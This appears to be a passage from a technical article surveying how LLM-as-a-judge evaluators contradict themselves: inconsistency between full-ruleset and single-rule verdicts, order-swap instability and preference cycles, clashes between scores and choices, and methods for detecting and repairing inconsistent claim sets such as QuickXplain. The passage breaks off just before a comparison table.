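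The repeated draws rule out random errors as the main cause. Liao and colleagues recalculated the inconsistency rate using the majority verdict from five draws. If a rule had a 2% chance of a random false flag on each draw, the probability of at least three false flags in five draws would be about 0.00008. Across 57 rules, only about 0.4% of innocent scenarios would still be falsely flagged. The inconsistency rate should therefore have fallen sharply, but it hardly changed.

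They also repeated each procedure and measured how often a judge disagreed with itself, averaging the rate for full-ruleset verdicts with the rate for the maximum of the separate verdicts. This average stayed low and fairly constant as the ruleset grew. If each separate verdict had a 2% chance of being a random false flag, the average would have risen from about 4% with two rules to 22% with 57.

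Neither check removes errors that repeat. If a judge wrongly flags the same scenario under the same rule all five times, the majority vote keeps the flag and the maximum passes it on. The difference between the two methods is stable, but some of it could still come from the judge consistently flagging too much in separate calls.

*Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that the effect on each rule grows with the number of rules. Judges graded answers to scientific questions from 0 to 4 on several criteria, both separately and together. For Qwen3-32B, the average difference between the two grades for a criterion rose from 0.20 points with two criteria to 0.36 with eight. Because this is an average rather than a maximum, it doesn't rise just because more criteria create more chances for a false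 flag. Each judge's grades also agreed at least 98% of the time when Yu and colleagues repeated the evaluations with different random seeds.

Their results on medical conversations show how small differences between the two methods add up over a list of criteria. Qwen3-32B gave the same verdict under both methods on 88.7% of the criteria, but all its verdicts matched in only 36% of conversations. With ten criteria and verdicts that change independently, we would expect all of them to match in about 0.887¹⁰ ≈ 30% of conversations.

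### Which verdict is right

A lenient verdict under the full ruleset may be correct, because rules can affect one another's meaning. Lawyers likewise interpret a text as a whole (the whole-text canon) and prefer readings that make its provisions compatible (the harmonious-reading canon). For example, a long reply to a difficult question seems to break "Be concise and conversational". But another of the 57 rules is to adapt the length to the user's objectives, so a judge given both rules could reasonably decide that the reply complies. The maximum criterion would count this reading as an inconsistency. The criterion also works badly when two rules conflict outright, because any reply would break at least one of them.

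Liao and colleagues accept that surrounding rules can matter, but they object that a judge model settles interactions between rules silently. The law usually settles them openly, for example through the clause of the US Constitution that makes federal law override state law. The published reasoning supports their objection. The judges mostly excuse replies because of their warnings or good intentions, not because another rule creates an exception. In the melatonin case, Claude Haiku 5.5 mentioned only "a minor concern about missing a safety disclaimer". However, these are selected examples, and Claude's reasoning is available only as a summary.

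The separate verdicts may also be too strict. A one-line rule such as "Be curious" is vague, and a judge that sees no other rule may look for a way the reply falls short. In one scenario, a chatbot suggested several physical tests to a user who felt unreal, including triggering the gag reflex with a toothbrush handle. Gemma judged this against "Try to prevent imminent real-world harm" alone, argued both sides at length, and leaned toward "yes". A reasonable person could have leaned toward "no".

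These cases have no answer key, and Liao and colleagues say that the Model Spec has no "ground truth". Models often disagree about such rules even when the number of rules in the prompt stays the same. In a study summarized in Princeton CITP's *Statutory Construction & Interpretation for AI*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) found that for 20 of 56 rules, models did not reach consensus on more than half of the scenarios tested.

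The closest available comparison of judges' verdicts with reference labels comes from a different task, checking whether a reply follows a user's instructions. In *RubricEval* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4.1 reached a balanced accuracy of 82.2% when it checked one requirement at a time and 70.4% when it checked the whole list. For Qwen2.5-32B, the figures were 77.4% and 69.9%. The earlier *Multi-Crit* (2025) also found that GPT-4o did worse when it judged all criteria in one pass, despite an instruction to treat each one independently.

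However, the design of the *RubricEval* comparison favours separate checks. Pan and colleagues kept only requirements on which four judges had disagreed when checking whole lists. They took most of the labels from cases where the same four judges agreed after checking each requirement separately. Human annotators agreed with 85% of a sample of the labels, so the advantage is probably real, but its size is uncertain. It may also be smaller for rules such as "Be warm", which are harder to apply than an instruction to include certain content.

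### Prompts that make judges check every rule

Liao and colleagues tried three prompts. One had the judge give only an overall verdict, another encouraged it to go through every rule first, and the last required a written verdict on each rule. The table shows how often the overall verdict differed from the maximum of the verdicts from separate calls.

| Judge | Overall verdict only | Encouraged to check each rule | Required to list each verdict |
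|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-32B | 75.1% | 72.4% | 65.6% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 72.0% | 66.3% | 72.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 62.8% | 51.2% | 47.2% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 58.6% | 58.4% | 61.5% |
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 44.2% | 38.2% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.6% | 41.2% | 40.0% |

Compared with asking only for an overall verdict, requiring a list significantly reduced inconsistency for three judges, increased it for Muse-Glimmer-30B and Claude Haiku 5.5, and made no difference for Gemma. Encouragement significantly reduced inconsistency for three judges and increased it for none, but the lowest inconsistency rate with encouragement was still 38%.

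### Consistency training

Another approach is to train the judge. Liao and colleagues recorded Gemma's verdicts on about 4,100 scenarios, with each rule judged in a separate call. They then trained Gemma with reinforcement learning, rewarding each full-ruleset verdict according to the estimated probability that it matched the maximum of the separate verdicts. A penalty kept Gemma's verdicts on single rules close to the original ones.

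On new scenarios, inconsistency fell from 70.9% to 37.5%. Training changed 36.4% of the verdicts on whole rulesets but only 3.7% of the verdicts on single rules. Gemma's reasoning about a ruleset averaged 2,200 tokens, up from 1,600.

This assumes that the trained judge should imitate the separate verdicts. Liao and colleagues point out that training in the opposite direction would be equally valid. If separate calls flag too much, the trained judge learns to do the same. With the 2% false-flag rate in the earlier example, answering "yes" on an innocent scenario would earn an average reward of 0.68, while the correct "no" would earn 0.32.

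The same training greatly reduced the inconsistency of the smaller model Qwen3-8B, but afterwards the model almost always answered that the reply broke the ruleset, which would make it useless for telling good replies from bad ones. These answers could count as consistent only because the model found some violation in most scenarios when it judged the rules in separate calls.

Yu and colleagues also trained judges to give the same verdicts when judging criteria together as they gave when judging each one separately. On the medical conversations, this training raised the share of lists on which Qwen3-8B's verdicts fully matched from 22% to 34%. But it also lowered the model's agreement with GPT-4.1, the reference judge, from 77.3% to 73.1% when criteria were judged together. That agreement rose slightly for the other three models.

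### Rewriting the rules

RuleForge, also by Liao and colleagues, rewrites the rules instead of changing the judge. A scenario generator looks for cases on which a panel of judges disagrees, and a rule amender rewords the rules to reduce the disagreement. The panel consists of Gemma prompted with twelve strategies for interpreting rules. RuleForge measures disagreement by applying the semantic entropy formula to the panel's verdicts. A penalty discourages changes that depart from the original intent.

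Liao and colleagues ran RuleForge ten times and tested the two rulesets with the highest training rewards. These made Gemma consistent on 17.8% and 21.4% of new scenarios where it had been inconsistent, and inconsistent on 4.0% where it had been consistent. If Gemma was initially inconsistent on about 70% of the new scenarios, it would still be inconsistent on more than half of them with either ruleset.

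Both rulesets add exceptions and explicit priorities, which may help by making it clear which rule matters more. But the gains may not carry over to other judges. When Liao and colleagues added the Model Spec's own hierarchy to the prompt, inconsistency fell for Gemma, GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-5.6 Luna, rose for Claude Haiku 5.5 and Muse-Glimmer-30B, and didn't change significantly for Olmo-3-32B.

The two rulesets also set different priorities. In one, rules 27 to 43, which mostly concern safety and the law, override all the others. In the other, the user's explicit instructions come first and those rules come second. A harmful request could therefore get opposite verdicts under the two rulesets, yet both made Gemma more consistent.

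Liao and colleagues consider both valid readings of their simplified rules, which had no hierarchy. In OpenAI's original, however, many safety rules are root rules that a user can't override. A judge could apply the ruleset that puts users first with perfect consistency and still approve replies that the Model Spec forbids. Liao and colleagues say people should check every ruleset RuleForge produces, and that its designers should choose the hierarchy themselves.

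## Judges whose rankings and scores contradict each other

A judge can contradict itself when it compares responses. Suppose it prefers response A to B, B to C, and C to A. No ranking of the three fits these verdicts, so if the responses have a correct ranking, at least one verdict is wrong.

Three tests work this way, and none of them needs an answer key:

1. **Swapping the order.** The judge compares A and B twice, once with each response shown first. It should prefer the same response both times.
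2. **Looking for cycles.** The judge compares every pair in a set of three or more responses. Its verdicts should fit a single ranking, possibly with ties.
3. **Comparing scores with choices.** The judge scores each response separately, then compares them in pairs. The response with the higher score should win.

### Order swaps and cycles in Sage

In December 2025, *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* introduced Sage, a suite of such tests built on 650 questions. Each question has six answers, which make 15 pairs. The judge compares every pair in both orders, so it gives 30 verdicts per question and 19,500 in total.

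Sage has two main measures. Intra-pair instability is the share of pairs on which the verdict changes after the swap, including changes between a win and a tie. Weak total order violation is the smallest number of the 30 verdicts that would have to change for all of them to fit one ranking.

In the easy set, the six answers to each question come from six models of very different ability. In the hard set, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote all six, so they are closer in quality.

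| Judge | Unstable pairs, easy set | Unstable pairs, hard set | Changes needed per question, hard set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.2% | 25.0% | 4.08 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.7% | 26.9% | 4.35 |
| GPT-5-Chat | 14.3% | 43.6% | 6.70 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 22.1% | 57.3% | 8.87 |

According to the paper's abstract, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 were inconsistent in nearly a quarter of difficult cases. The detailed results support this only for Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5-Chat, the only GPT-5 model listed, changed its verdict on 43.6% of hard pairs.

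The second measure mostly counts order effects again, although it should detect cycles. Each unstable pair forces at least one change, because no ranking fits both verdicts on that pair. Gemini 2.5 Pro had 0.25 × 15 = 3.75 unstable pairs per hard question, which leaves only about 0.33 of its 4.08 changes for cycles and other conflicts between pairs.

The measure is still useful as a lower bound on errors. At least 4.08 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 30 verdicts per hard question, or about 14%, don't fit the correct ranking, whatever that ranking is. For GPT-5-Chat, the minimum is 22%. Mistakes between nearly equal answers may matter little when a chatbot only has to pick one to show, but they matter more in training, where a judge's preferences among similar answers from one model determine what that model learns.

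Some newer judges are much more stable. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) swapped the order of responses for 17 judges on MT-Bench and JudgeBench. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro changed their verdicts on 2% to 4% of pairs, and GPT-5.4 on about 11%. These rates aren't directly comparable with those on Sage's hard set, because the pairs are different and may be easier to tell apart. All three models now have successors.

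### How a low average can hide cycles

A set of six answers contains 20 groups of three. If 2% of these groups form cycles, independently of one another, the chance that a question has at least one cycle is

1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 33%

The judge would look 98% consistent, but for a third of the questions its verdicts could not be turned into a ranking of the answers. The share of questions affected would be lower if cycles cluster on the same questions, as they may in practice.

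The average also looks better than it should because random verdicts produce few cycles. A judge that flips a coin for each of the three pairs in a group would avoid cycles 75% of the time, since only two of the eight possible outcomes are cycles.

### Rubrics, debates and human raters

Sage suggests that judges may apply different criteria to different pairs of answers to the same question, which it calls situational preference. To test this, a judge wrote one rubric per question and used it for every pair. On the hard set, the share of unstable pairs fell from 42.7% to 35.8%. Raising the reasoning effort of gpt-oss-120b from low to high lowered it only to 41.6%. Shifting criteria therefore seem to explain only part of the instability.

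Panels of different models helped slightly. On the hard set, 24.5% of pairs were unstable for a panel of three strong models, compared with 25.0% for its best member. Debates between copies of one model mostly made judgments less stable. On the same set, they raised Qwen3-4B's share of unstable pairs from 38.6% to 65.1%, although they lowered the larger Qwen3-30B's share from 64.9% to 51.8%.

Twenty graduate students also compared answers to 50 of the questions. Their verdicts differed between the two orders of the answers on 14.5% of easy pairs and 33.2% of hard ones, which the researchers take as evidence that human judgment is an unreliable gold standard. However, different students judged the two orders of each pair, so these rates mix order effects with ordinary disagreement and don't show how often one person would contradict themselves. They therefore can't be fairly compared with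 the rates of a single model.

### Why a panel can cycle

Combining verdicts from several judges can create cycles even if every judge is perfectly consistent. Suppose three judges rank three responses as follows:

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | A | B | C |
| Judge 2 | B | C | A |
| Judge 3 | C | A | B |

Judges 1 and 3 prefer A to B, judges 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and judges 2 and 3 prefer C to A. A panel that decides each pair by majority vote therefore prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. This is the voting paradox, known since the 18th century.

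A cycle in a panel's verdicts is therefore no evidence that any member contradicted itself. The members may simply value different things.

A single judge can produce the same cycle while applying the same rule to every pair. This can happen if it compares responses on three criteria, such as accuracy, clarity and brevity, and prefers whichever response wins on at least two. Each criterion then corresponds to one of the three judges. A fixed rubric doesn't rule this out unless it also specifies how to combine the criteria.

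Averaging scores prevents cycles, because each response gets one number and numbers can't form a cycle. If each judge in the table gives 3, 2 and 1 points, all three responses tie at an average of 2.

### What a whole-number score leaves out

However, a judge's scores can conflict with its own choices. In Sage, GPT-5-Chat gave one answer a higher score and also chose it in a direct comparison for 77.7% of easy pairs and 41.5% of hard ones. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the rates were 68.5% and 32.5%. Ties probably explain much of why the rates for hard pairs are below the 50% expected from guessing. Similar answers often get the same score, so neither counts as the higher-scoring one.

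Wang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *TrustJudge*, blame these conflicts mainly on whole-number scores. A language model assigns a probability to every score it could give, but the usual method keeps only one score. For example, suppose a judge's probabilities for two responses are:

| | Score 3 | Score 4 | Score 5 | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 0% | 51% | 49% | 4.49 |
| Response B | 49% | 51% | 0% | 3.51 |

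The most probable score is 4 for both responses, so they tie. Their expected scores, which weight each possible score by its probability, differ by almost a full point. If the judge then prefers A in a direct comparison, that preference agrees with the expected scores but conflicts with the tie.

TrustJudge has the judge score on a finer scale, such as 1 to 100, then takes the expected score and converts it back to the original range. For direct comparisons, it adds the judge's probabilities for each outcome across both orders of the answers. Suppose the judge gives A 55%, B 35% and a tie 10% when A comes first, and A 30%, B 60% and a tie 10% when B comes first. The usual method records a tie because the two orders produce different winners. TrustJudge gets totals of 0.85 for A, 0.95 for B and 0.20 for a tie, so it picks B.

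Wang and colleagues presented the method at ICLR 2026. With Llama-3.1-70B as the judge, conflicts between scores and choices fell from 23.32% to 14.89% of pairs. The share of small response sets that contained a cycle or a conflict involving ties fell from 15.22% to 4.40%.

Part of this improvement follows from having fewer ties. Wang and colleagues count a judge as inconsistent if it calls A and B equal, and B and C equal, but prefers A to C. They found that most inconsistencies in direct comparisons involved ties. But such verdicts are reasonable if "equal" means "too close to tell", since two small differences can add up to a noticeable one.

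Accuracy in direct comparisons also rose, by 1.19 to 6.85 percentage points depending on the model. However, the accuracy measure counts a tie as wrong whenever one response is better, so even breaking ties at random would raise it. A comparison with random tie-breaking would be more convincing evidence.

Evidence from inside the models supports the idea that the answer format discards information. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues, 2026) traces which internal components affected the answers of five open-weight models. Ratings and yes-or-no answers shared many components in the middle and later layers, then relied on separate ones near the output. This suggests that a model can form one assessment and convert it into conflicting answers. In one example, Gemma-3-12B rated the similarity of two descriptions of a boy jumping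 into a lake at 3 out of 5, but answered "No" when asked whether they were similar. This conflict is mild, since 3 is the middle of the scale.

### Verdicts that contradict their written reasons

Judges often explain their verdicts, so researchers can also check whether the explanation supports the verdict. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) asked five models whether short Python programs met their requirements, using over 700 tasks that each had a correct and a faulty program. GPT-4o then checked whether each explanation matched its verdict, without judging the code itself.

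GPT-4o's reviews contained 61 contradictions, or about 2% of its explained verdicts. In 93% of these, it rejected the program while its explanation implied that the program was fine. Gemini 2.0 Flash's reviews contained 147 contradictions, or about 5%, and in 88% of these it accepted the program while describing a defect. These counts depend on GPT-4o's labels, including its labels for its own reviews, and both models are old.

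The order of the prompt may explain some of these contradictions. It put the verdict before the explanation, so a model could correct a mistaken verdict only in the explanation. When the two disagree, the explanation may therefore be the correct one.

Asking for explanations didn't make the verdicts more accurate overall. GPT-4o wrongly rejected 26.2% of correct programs on the HumanEval benchmark when it gave only a verdict, and 58.5% when it also had to explain. It accepted fewer faulty programs when it explained, but that rate was already low without explanations, at 2.4%.

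Simple keyword checks for such contradictions are unreliable. *Who judges the judges?* (Dussert, 2026) describes small models that named a violation of a regulation but still marked the response compliant. Dussert's proposed indicator flags a "compliant" verdict if the explanation contains a phrase such as "does not" or "no". It would also flag the explanation "The response does not mislead the user", which supports the verdict.

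### What passing the tests proves

Consistent verdicts, like consistent claims, can still be wrong. A judge would pass all three tests if it called every pair a tie and gave every response the same score, or if it always preferred the longer response and scored responses by their length.

Real judges can move toward the first of these extremes. Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, studied judges that favoured answers with citations even when the citations added nothing. In one set of pairs, GPT-5.5 chose the slightly worse answer 50.5% of the time when that answer had citations. Stricter instructions to ignore citations reduced that rate to zero, but they also made judges declare ties between answers of different quality, including pairs where one answer omitted a necessary step. Accuracy stayed at 93% or higher when one answer was plainly wrong, so a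 test with only obvious errors would have missed the problem.

Consistency is still useful evidence of a judge's accuracy. Across the thirteen models tested in Sage, instability had a rank correlation of 0.89 with error rates on questions with known answers. Norman and colleagues' results show why this correlation isn't enough to validate a particular judge. Their study covers 21 judges and about 541,000 verdicts, and includes JudgeBench, where one response in each pair is objectively correct.

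| Judge | Agreement with itself when repeated | Verdicts changed by swapping | Chance-corrected agreement with the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.974 | 2.2% | 0.875 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.978 | 2.0% | 0.841 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.878 | 15.6% | 0.715 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.933 | 10.5% | 0.606 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.979 | 36.7% | 0.289 |

Qwen 3 8B repeated its verdicts as reliably as the two best judges, but swapping the order of the responses changed more than a third of its verdicts. Repeatability doesn't show that a judge is accurate, since a judge that always chose the first response would give the same verdict every time. GPT-5.4 was more stable than MiniMax M2.7 on both tests but agreed less with the correct labels. Norman and colleagues switched off or limited the reasoning of several models, so those models might do better in normal use.

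### Agreement corrected for chance

The last column uses Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance with the same formula as Mancoridis and Hitzig's agreement score. Kappa's chance level is the agreement expected if the two raters chose independently, each using the labels as often as they actually do. For example, if a judge and a human each choose the first response half the time, they would agree on 50% of pairs by chance.

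On MT-Bench, the judges' raw agreement with human raters was 34 to 41 percentage points higher than their kappa. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, had raw agreement of 84.9% and a kappa of 0.511. Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to chance agreement, which they put at about one third because there are three labels (A, B and tie). But correcting for chance alone would give a kappa of about (0.849 − 0.333) / 0.667 ≈ 0.77. Most of the remaining gap probably comes from ties, because the raw figure leaves out pairs that humans called ties, while kappa seems to include them. A kappa of 0.511 would then correspond to agreement on about 67% of all pairs.

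Kappa can also mislead when one label dominates. RewardBench, the third benchmark, normally puts the better response first in every pair when a language model acts as judge. If a judge picks the first response 90% of the time, it agrees with the labels on 90% of pairs, but the agreement expected by chance is also 90%, so kappa is 0, as it is at any other rate below 100%. Norman and colleagues avoided this by randomizing the order.

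### Alarms that need no answer key

Kappa needs labels, which developers often don't have. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) instead checks whether two judges could both be as accurate as required. If they disagree on even one item with a single right answer, they can't both be perfect. For weaker requirements, the method tries every possible number of correct answers of each kind and checks whether both judges could meet the requirement. If they couldn't in any of these cases, at least one judge must fall short.

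Suppose two judges check the same 100 responses. Judge 1 flags 70 as faulty and judge 2 flags 20. We require each judge to correctly label at least 80% of the faulty responses and at least 80% of the sound ones. Let *F* be the unknown number of faulty responses.

- Judge 1 can correctly flag at most *F* responses and wrongly flag at most 20% of the rest. So 70 ≤ *F* + 0.2(100 − *F*), which means that *F* is at least 63.
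- Judge 2 must flag at least 80% of the faulty responses. So 0.8*F* ≤ 20, which means that *F* is at most 25.

No value of *F* satisfies both conditions, so at least one judge fails the requirement. The alarm has no false positives as long as every response is either faulty or sound. But it can't identify which judge failed, and it may not go off when both fail. If both judges had flagged the same 70 responses, their flags would be consistent with *F* being 70 and both judges being perfect, so the alarm would not go off even if all 70 responses were sound.

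## Claims that agree in pairs but cannot all be true

Suppose a chatbot tells a traveller three things:

- The train arrives at either 8 or 9 a.m.
- It doesn't arrive at 8.
- It doesn't arrive at 9.

Any two of these three claims can be true together, but all three can't. If the train arrives at 9, only the last claim is false. If it arrives at 8, only the second is false, and if it arrives at noon, only the first is false. Song, Son and Lee (2025) use this example in *Introducing Verification Task of Set Consistency with Set-Consistency Energy Networks* to show how a check that compares claims in pairs can miss a contradiction. A judge's verdicts can be inconsistent in the same way. If it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, any two of those verdicts fit a ranking, but all three don't.

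Such a conflict is a structural contradiction, which means it comes from how the claims relate to one another and can't be seen in any one of them alone. Entailment models are poorly suited to finding these contradictions because they compare two texts at a time.

False alarms also add up when a checker compares every pair, as they can when a judge checks 57 rules one at a time. A set of 30 claims has 30 × 29 / 2 = 435 pairs. If a checker wrongly flags 1% of compatible pairs, and its errors are independent, it would raise at least one false alarm on about 99% of consistent sets.

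Song and colleagues had GPT-4o check sets of questions and answers in which every contradiction included two directly conflicting answers, so checking pairs should have been enough. But GPT-4o's average F1 score across the two labels was 0.57 when it was given one pair at a time and 0.93 when it was given the whole set. False alarms probably explain the lower score for pairs. On a harder dataset, where some contradictions need three or more sentences, GPT-4o scored 0.49 with pairs and 0.71 with whole sets. Labelling every set inconsistent would have scored 0.42.

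### Loops of claims

A structural contradiction can involve any number of claims. Suppose five committee members each voted yes or no, and a report makes these claims:

- Ben voted the same way as Ana.
- Cara voted the same way as Ben.
- Dev voted the same way as Cara.
- Eve voted the same way as Dev.
- Ana voted the opposite way to Eve.

If we start from Ana's vote and go around the loop, we arrive back at Ana with the opposite vote, which is impossible. A loop like this is consistent only if it contains an even number of "opposite" claims, because each one switches the vote and we must end with the vote we started with. Changing any single claim from "same" to "opposite", or back, therefore changes whether the whole set is consistent. *Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets* (He, Kirschbaum and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) uses this construction, known as parity, to show that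 a conflict may depend on every claim at once.

Checking larger groups doesn't solve the problem. In a contradictory loop of 1,001 voters, any 1,000 of the claims are consistent, just as any 100 of the 101 lottery claims were. Language models may also find it hard to determine parity, meaning whether the number of "opposite" claims is odd or even. He and colleagues cite research showing that transformers, the type of neural network most language models use, have difficulty with parity, but warn that this doesn't prove a limit on judges. A model that writes out its reasoning could count the "opposite" claims.

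Database researchers worked out decades ago when pairwise comparison is enough to establish consistency, and *Global Coherence* (Heng, 2026) applies their theorem to teams of AI agents. Roughly, we link claims that concern the same thing. If the links form a tree, and linked claims allow exactly the same possibilities for whatever they share, the whole set is consistent. If the links form a loop, claims can pass this test and still conflict. Each claim about the committee allows both a yes and a no from the people it mentions, so every linked pair passes the test.

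This test is stricter than asking whether two claims can both be true. The train claims form a tree, since "It doesn't arrive at 8" and "It doesn't arrive at 9" are each linked only to "The train arrives at either 8 or 9". They fail the test because "either 8 or 9" allows an arrival at 8, which "It doesn't arrive at 8" rules out. We can find the contradiction by narrowing "either 8 or 9" to "9" and comparing that with "It doesn't arrive at 9". Passing restrictions along the links like this exposes any contradiction on a tree, but in the committee example there is nothing to narrow.

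Loops also cause contradictions in real data. Heng examined 45 networks of public ontologies (structured catalogues of categories), in which links mark categories in different catalogues as the same. In 23 of the networks, chains of links implied that two separate categories in one catalogue were identical, which no pairwise check could detect. These are errors only if no catalogue lists the same category twice, which Heng assumes. In 9 of 40 merges, AI agents that each saw part of the data created conflicts of this kind. A pairwise check flagged none of them, while a check of the whole network removed all nine.

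### The smallest repair

A minimal conflicting set is a set of claims that can't all be true, but could be if any one were removed. The three train claims form such a set, and so do the five claims about the committee. Every inconsistent set contains at least one, because we can keep removing claims that aren't needed for the conflict until every remaining claim is needed.

We can repair an inconsistent set by deleting claims, ideally as few as possible, until the rest are consistent. A deletion works exactly when it removes at least one claim from every minimal conflicting set, as He and colleagues prove. Claims that meet this condition are called a hitting set. If any minimal conflicting set is left intact, the remaining claims still conflict. If none is, the remaining claims must be consistent, because every inconsistent set contains a minimal conflicting set.

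Finding the smallest repair is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case in time polynomial in the number of claims. Heng shows this with a problem much like the committee. Suppose every claim states that two people voted in opposite ways. To delete as few claims as possible, we have to divide the people into yes and no voters so that as many claims as possible hold. This is the Max-Cut problem, which is NP-hard. We can easily detect a contradiction among the same claims by assuming one person's vote, following the claims from person to person, and checking whether anyone must have voted both ways.

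When there are few conflicts, a program can find the smallest set of claims to delete by trying every option. Otherwise, it can use a greedy method, which repeatedly deletes the claim that appears in the most remaining conflicts. With *m* known conflicts, this method deletes at most 1 + ln *m* times as many claims as necessary, or about 2.6 times as many for five conflicts.

### BeliefBank, ConCoRD and energy networks

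Some earlier systems changed a model's answers rather than deleting them. *BeliefBank* (Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues, 2021) stores the answers of Macaw, the question-answering model mentioned earlier, alongside rules such as "if something is a dog, it has a tail", and gives each answer and rule a weight. A solver, a program that decides whether formulas can all be true together, then looks for the assignment of true and false that minimises the total weight of the answers and rules it violates.

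For example, suppose the model gives a weight of 0.9 to the claim that a poodle is a dog and 0.6 to the claim that a poodle has no tail, and the rule that dogs have tails has a weight of 0.8. These three cannot all be true, so the solver rejects the one with the lowest weight and returns the answer that a poodle has a tail.

Kassner and colleagues gathered about 2,600 rules and tested the system on 12,525 facts about 85 animals and plants. The answers went from satisfying 72.5% of applicable rules to 96.0%, and the F1 score for identifying true statements rose from 69.3% to 85.8%. But some corrections were wrong. Macaw had correctly said that a rat is not a cat, and the solver reversed this because rats have tails and, according to Macaw, catch mice. Together, several weak rules supporting the change outweighed a strong rule against it.

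*Enhancing Self-Consistency and Performance of Pre-Trained Language Models through Natural Language Inference* (Mitchell, Noh and colleagues, 2022) introduces ConCoRD, which replaces the handmade rules with an entailment model. In one example, a language model ranks Tbilisi first as the capital of both Afghanistan and Georgia. The entailment model detects that these answers conflict, and the solver switches the answer for Afghanistan to the second-ranked one, Kabul.

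ConCoRD raised a Macaw model's F1 score from 0.83 to 0.91 and its consistency from 0.84 to 0.92 on the same kind of animal and plant questions. When Mitchell and colleagues used the handmade rules instead, the answers were slightly more consistent (0.93) but less accurate (F1 of 0.86).

ConCoRD's entailment model compares two statements at a time, so it would probably miss the contradiction about the train. It has a better chance with Macaw's claims that a sparrow is a bird, that birds have feet and that sparrows don't. These also conflict only as a set of three, but the model may have learned that birds have feet, and if so it can detect a conflict between "A sparrow is a bird" and "A sparrow does not have feet". The arrival time of a particular train isn't general knowledge of this kind. BeliefBank's rules can cover more than two statements, but someone has to write them.

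Song and colleagues instead trained a small language model to read a whole set of statements and return a single number, called its energy. During training, the model compares a consistent set *C* with an inconsistent set *I*, and the penalty is

max(0, *E*(*C*) − *E*(*I*) + α)

The penalty is zero only if the inconsistent set has the higher energy by at least the margin α. After training on both datasets, the network scored 0.97 on the questions and answers and 0.94 on the harder sentences, well above GPT-4o. But when the researchers trained it on one dataset and tested it on the other, it scored 0.51 and 0.43, not much better than labelling everything inconsistent. It had apparently learned how contradictions look in each dataset rather than a general test for them.

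### Finding a conflict by hand

He and colleagues use neither rules nor special training. Their method, QXR, works as follows:

1. A language model judge reads all the claims and says whether they are consistent. If they are, the method stops.
2. If they aren't, the QuickXplain algorithm finds a minimal conflicting set by asking the judge about smaller groups.
3. The method deletes a claim from that set and returns to step 1.

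Ulrich Junker published QuickXplain in 2004, and Rodler (2020), in *Understanding the QuickXPlain Algorithm*, later supplied a proof that it works. To see how it finds a conflict, take these eight claims:

1. The budget meeting took place in Leeds.
2. The budget meeting lasted two hours.
3. The budget meeting was on Monday or Tuesday.
4. Ana attended the budget meeting.
5. Everyone at the budget meeting voted for the plan.
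6. The plan costs £2 million.
7. Ana attended no meetings on Monday or Tuesday.
8. Ana didn't vote for the plan.

The eight claims contain two minimal conflicting sets, {3, 4, 7} and {4, 5, 8}, the same pattern as in an example of Rodler's. Every pair of claims is compatible. Claims 1–4 and claims 5–8 are also consistent when checked separately, because each conflicting set has members in both halves.

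QuickXplain deals with this by keeping one half in view while it searches the other. With a judge that makes no mistakes, the search goes like this:

| Query | Claims shown to the judge | Consistent? | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–8 | No | There is a conflict to find |
| 2 | 1–4 | Yes | The conflict needs a claim from 5–8 |
| 3 | 1–6 | Yes | It needs claim 7 or 8 |
| 4 | 1–7 | No | Keep 7 and drop 8 |
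| 5 | 1–4 and 7 | No | Drop 5 and 6 |
| 6 | 7 | Yes | The conflict needs a claim from 1–4 |
| 7 | 1, 2 and 7 | Yes | It needs claim 3 or 4 |
| 8 | 1, 2, 3 and 7 | Yes | Keep 4 |
| 9 | 1, 2, 4 and 7 | Yes | Keep 3 |
| 10 | 3, 4 and 7 | No | Drop 1 and 2 |

The search returns claims 3, 4 and 7. If we set claim 7 aside and search again, we get claims 4, 5 and 8. Claim 4, that Ana attended the meeting, is in both conflicts, so deleting it makes the other seven claims consistent. Deleting any other single claim would leave a conflict.

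QXR wouldn't necessarily find this smallest repair. In their experiments, He and colleagues treated each collection of claims as one set, so the method found one conflict per round without identifying which of its claims also appeared in other conflicts. If it deleted claim 3 in the first round, it would have to delete another claim in the next. The 1 + ln *m* limit doesn't rule this out, because it applies only to conflicts the method has already collected.

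### The number of queries

QuickXplain needs at most on the order of *k* log *n* queries to find a conflict of *k* claims among *n*. No method based on yes-or-no queries about groups of claims can do much better when conflicts are small. For example, there are 56 ways to choose three claims out of eight, but five yes-or-no answers have only 2⁵ = 32 possible combinations, so finding a conflict of three claims takes at least six queries in the worst case.

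The bound for the whole repair is on the order of *I* × *m* × *k* log *N* queries, where *N* is the number of claims, *I* is the number of rounds and *m* is the number of groups that have to be consistent (1 if all the claims form one group). With 30 claims and four conflicts of two claims each (*k* = 2), *k* log₂ *N* is about 10 per round, so the repair takes roughly 40 queries, times some constant. Checking every pair would take 435 queries and miss any structural contradictions. Asking a model to repair the whole set directly takes one query.

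### Direct judging compared with QXR

He and colleagues built test sets of about 30 claims from two fact-checking datasets, VitaminC and FEVER, and planted contradictions in most of them. In the direct method, a model read all the claims at once and returned a consistent selection. In QXR, the same model answered the consistency queries. The table shows the share of valid claims each method kept. Valid claims are those left after a smallest possible repair.

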